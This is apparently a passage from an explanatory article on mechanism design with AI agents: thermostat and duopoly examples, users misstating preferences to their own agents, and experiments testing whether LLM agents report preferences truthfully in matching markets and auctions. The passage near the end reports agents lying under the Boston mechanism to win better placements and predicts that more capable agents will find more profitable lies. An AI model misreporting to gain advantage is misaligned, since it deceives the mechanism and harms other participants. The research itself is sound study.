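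No people took part in these tests, and Dube added the cap, which was not part of any model's safety training. The tests therefore show that such a cap rewards exaggeration, but not how often users would notice.

If all three flatmates have agents that subtract a degree from their requests, each flatmate can ask for one degree more, and the room stays at 20. Dube proves that such adjustments can keep the outcome the same whenever everyone has a dominant strategy and the constraint preserves capability. The outcome may change when people need to coordinate. Suppose two flatmates can keep Saturday free for a joint dinner. The dinner is worth 4 to each if both keep the day free, but a flatmate who does so alone gets nothing. Making separate plans is worth 3 to each. A rule against risky commitments still lets each agent choose the best response to a flatmate who makes separate plans, but it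 rules out the dinner, so their total falls from 8 to 6.

### Agents that learn from each other

A person may gain by lying even to an agent that faithfully pursues the goal she gives it. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study agents that play the same game many times and learn which actions serve their users best.

In one of their examples, scaled up here, two firms sell the same product. The price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of units they make, and each unit costs 60 dollars to make. If both firms tell their agents the true cost, each agent settles on 20 units and each firm earns 400 dollars. If only the first firm lies and says its cost is 45, its agent makes 30 units, the other agent cuts back to 15, and the first firm earns 450. Its agent would not have found this by itself, because it responds to what the other agent does without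 considering how the other will react. But the second firm can lie too, and in equilibrium both claim a cost of 48 and earn only 288 dollars each.

A strategyproof mechanism doesn't solve this problem. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. But Kolumbus and Nisan report that users of learning agents can gain by misstating their values to their own agents. The mechanism's guarantee assumes the other bids are fixed, but over many rounds one agent's bids affect what the others learn to bid. The danger is therefore greater when agents negotiate a thermostat setting every day than when they choose a school once.

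### Do AI agents report truthfully?

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in simulated markets with five applicants and five places. Each agent received a list of preferences, knew everyone else's, and submitted a ranking. The researchers ran each combination of model, procedure and market 100 times.

| Procedure | Strategyproof for applicants? | Honest AI agents | Honest people |
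|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Choosing in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The efficiency-adjusted version sets aside some priorities that block other applicants without helping the person who holds them. For the first two procedures, the agents and the people had the same instructions and markets, so those comparisons are the most reliable. How honestly people report varies a lot between experiments, so the gap could be larger or smaller with other participants.

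The agents were more honest under deferred acceptance than under the adjusted version, as the theory predicts, while people were less honest. But the agents didn't always follow the theory. Top trading cycles, in which applicants swap their priorities, is also strategyproof, yet Gemini's honesty under it was mostly between 70 and 90 percent. Describing the market as one for jobs instead of schools lowered average honesty by about 4 percentage points, although the rules were the same.

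Some agents named the procedure and its dominant strategy even though their instructions mentioned neither. They probably learned about these well-known procedures from their training data, so they may do worse with a rule invented for one office.

The results can also differ between similar models. Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction modeled on the second-price rule 30 times with each of two small Llama models. The winner bid its exact value in all 30 auctions with one model, but in only one auction with the other. The bidder with the highest value won all 60 auctions, so checking only who won would have missed this difference.

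### Simpler questions and clearer explanations

Obviously strategyproof mechanisms make it easier for people to see that honesty is safe. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tests whether these mechanisms also help AI agents, using four older models that still make mistakes: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3.

In a sealed second-price auction with values of up to 49 dollars, the models bid 0.50 to 5.30 dollars too little on average. Their most common plan was to bid just below their value to keep a profit, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. Every model did better in the step-by-step version, where the price rises and each bidder decides whether to stay in. The average shortfall there was 0.10 to 1.20 dollars.

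The evidence from matching is less clear. When the models ranked four schools for deferred acceptance, they put between 1 and 8 percent of school pairs in the wrong order. In the step-by-step version, the system asked questions such as whether a particular school was the student's favorite among those left. Two models made no mistakes in more than 175 decisions each, Gemma made 3 in 210, and Claude made 16 in 194. We can't tell from these figures whether the steps helped, because a wrong answer and a wrongly ordered pair are different kinds of error.

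When the instructions included a short explanation that "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate" and that a ranking sets only the order of applications, the average share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 4.2 percent to 0.2 percent. Encouraging the models to think harder often increased errors. The share rose to 7.8 percent when they had to plan for a first rejection, and to 9.1 percent when they had to consider what others expected of them.

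Giving the models a cautious personality raised errors further, to about 19 percent. This matters for personal agents because a user may well tell hers to be careful. Under deferred acceptance, a cautious applicant who cares only about which school she gets should still rank the schools honestly.

An agent's description of its strategy does not reliably show whether the agent has improved. In the auction, explaining to the models that a bid decides only whether they win, not what they pay, reduced the average error from 3.20 to 1.95 dollars. Yet none of the 600 plans the models wrote after reading this explanation repeated the point. To find out whether an agent reports truthfully, a designer should assign it preferences and compare its reports with them.

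Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, bid an average of 3 cents away from their true values in the standard auction. But when Zhu and colleagues described the same rule as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to 8.70 dollars. Many of its plans correctly derived the best bid for a different auction, in which winners pay what they bid. GPT-5 was unaffected. The new wording resembles the menu description that helped people most in the experiment by Gonczarowski and colleagues, so wording that works for people needs to be tested separately on agents.

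### Fewer mistakes or better lies?

Agents could avoid many of the errors people make under strategyproof rules. For example, an agent that understands deferred acceptance would not leave a subsidized course off an applicant's list. But the agents in these experiments started with a complete and correct list of preferences. In practice, an agent has to infer what its owner wants from conversation and past behavior, and it may infer wrongly even if it reports truthfully. None of these experiments tested the whole process, from a person to her agent to the mechanism.

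Under rules that reward lying, agents may do more damage than people. In the matching experiment, they often misreported under immediate acceptance (the Boston mechanism), and many got better places by doing so. They lied less skillfully under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, where lies often backfired even when a profitable lie was available. The agents also knew everyone's preferences, which made lying easier than it is in most school systems, though flatmates' agents might know nearly as much.

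More capable agents will probably find more lies that benefit their users. A student's agent could run the kind of automated search that Budish, Gao and colleagues used to find one in a course-assignment system. This weakens the argument that people in a large group will be honest because working out a lie takes effort. An exactly strategyproof rule doesn't rely on lies being hard to work out, so it becomes more valuable as agents improve.

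Building agents that refuse to lie does not solve the problem on its own, because owners can lie to their agents. Suppose the assistant goes back to averaging the flatmates' temperatures, and every agent passes on exactly what its owner says. The third flatmate can get 25 degrees instead of 21 by telling her agent that she likes 37, which it reports in good faith. The agent's within-range regret is 4 units, the same amount she could gain by lying to the assistant herself. If the assistant uses the median rule instead, she has no reason to lie to her agent or to the assistant.
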